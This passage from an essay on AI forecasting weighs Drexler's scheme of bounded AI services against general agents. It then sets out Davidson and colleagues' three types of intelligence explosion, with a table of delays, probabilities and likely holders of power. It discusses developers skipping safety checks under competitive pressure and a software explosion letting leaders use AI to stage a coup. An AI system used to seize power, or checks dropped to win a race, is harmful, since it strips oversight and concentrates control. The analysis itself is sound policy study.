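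Peter McCluskey, who also reviewed Drexler's report, tried to estimate how much dividing the work would slow it down, using a cure for cancer as his example. In Drexler's scheme, people would break the goal into narrower ones, with help from AI, and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey thought this might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with handing the whole problem to an agent. He had found no realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong reason to use the agent, but he thought this one was close enough to be unsettling.

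The success of general-purpose language models is stronger evidence against Drexler's expectation of separate systems than against his proposal for organising the work. A developer can still give each copy of a general model one bounded task, check the result, and end the session, even though every copy could do many other things.

Whether people will keep doing this depends partly on the speed of progress. If AI doubles in efficiency every year, a developer that spends an extra month on checks falls behind by about 6%. If it doubles every month, the same delay leaves the developer with half the efficiency of a rival that skipped the checks. Drexler's services are therefore easier to defend in a slow takeoff, which the many-skills picture doesn't guarantee.

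### Three types of intelligence explosion

Even if AI work stays divided into services, one company could own them all. Hanson thinks people who fear this should first remove the advantages that large technology firms already have. For example, large firms can more easily bear the fixed costs of regulation, and governments tax trade between firms but not within them. Removing these advantages might help services compete, but it would do little about a company that had most of the chips.

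How many people and countries share in the power depends largely on what AI has to automate. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops. In the *software* loop, AI improves the methods that developers use to train and run AI. In the *chip technology* loop, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips. The loops can combine into three types of intelligence explosion:

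| Type | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who has power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to produce a large stock of new chips | about 75% | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
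| All three loops | Years, to build chip factories | about 90% | Also owners of mines, energy and construction, with bigger roles for China and the Gulf states |

The chances are rough estimates that don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. They increase down the table because each type includes the loops above it. An explosion that needs more of the economy would spread power more widely but start more slowly.

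The software type would spread power least. Whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms at the start could go fastest, because there would be no time to build many more chips. Tom's Hardware lists a forthcoming Huawei chip at 2 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) and an Nvidia one at 50, both for the low-precision arithmetic used to run models. At that ratio, a Chinese developer would need 25 of the Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip. Davidson and colleagues warn that a large enough software explosion could concentrate power in a single country or company, whose leaders might use AI to stage a coup.

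A full industrial explosion better fits the gradualist's expectation that power will be dispersed, since it would need many firms in many countries. But power can still be concentrated within each country. Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian governments may have an advantage because they can permit rapid construction and maintain higher savings rates.

They find three sequences fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip design aren't enough to accelerate progress, so it starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up as industry expands. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then slows until chips catch up. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology also shortens the delays in making chips.

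The many-skills picture doesn't rule out any of these, but it gives some reason to expect AI to master software research well before it can design chips or build factories. The first explosion, if there is one, would then be the type that concentrates power most. How long that concentration lasted would depend on how much software could improve without better chips. If progress stalled after a thousandfold gain, the countries that make chips and build factories would regain much of their influence. But Davidson and colleagues estimate, very uncertainly, that software has room for about a trillionfold improvement, and a leader that got even halfway there might not need those countries' cooperation.
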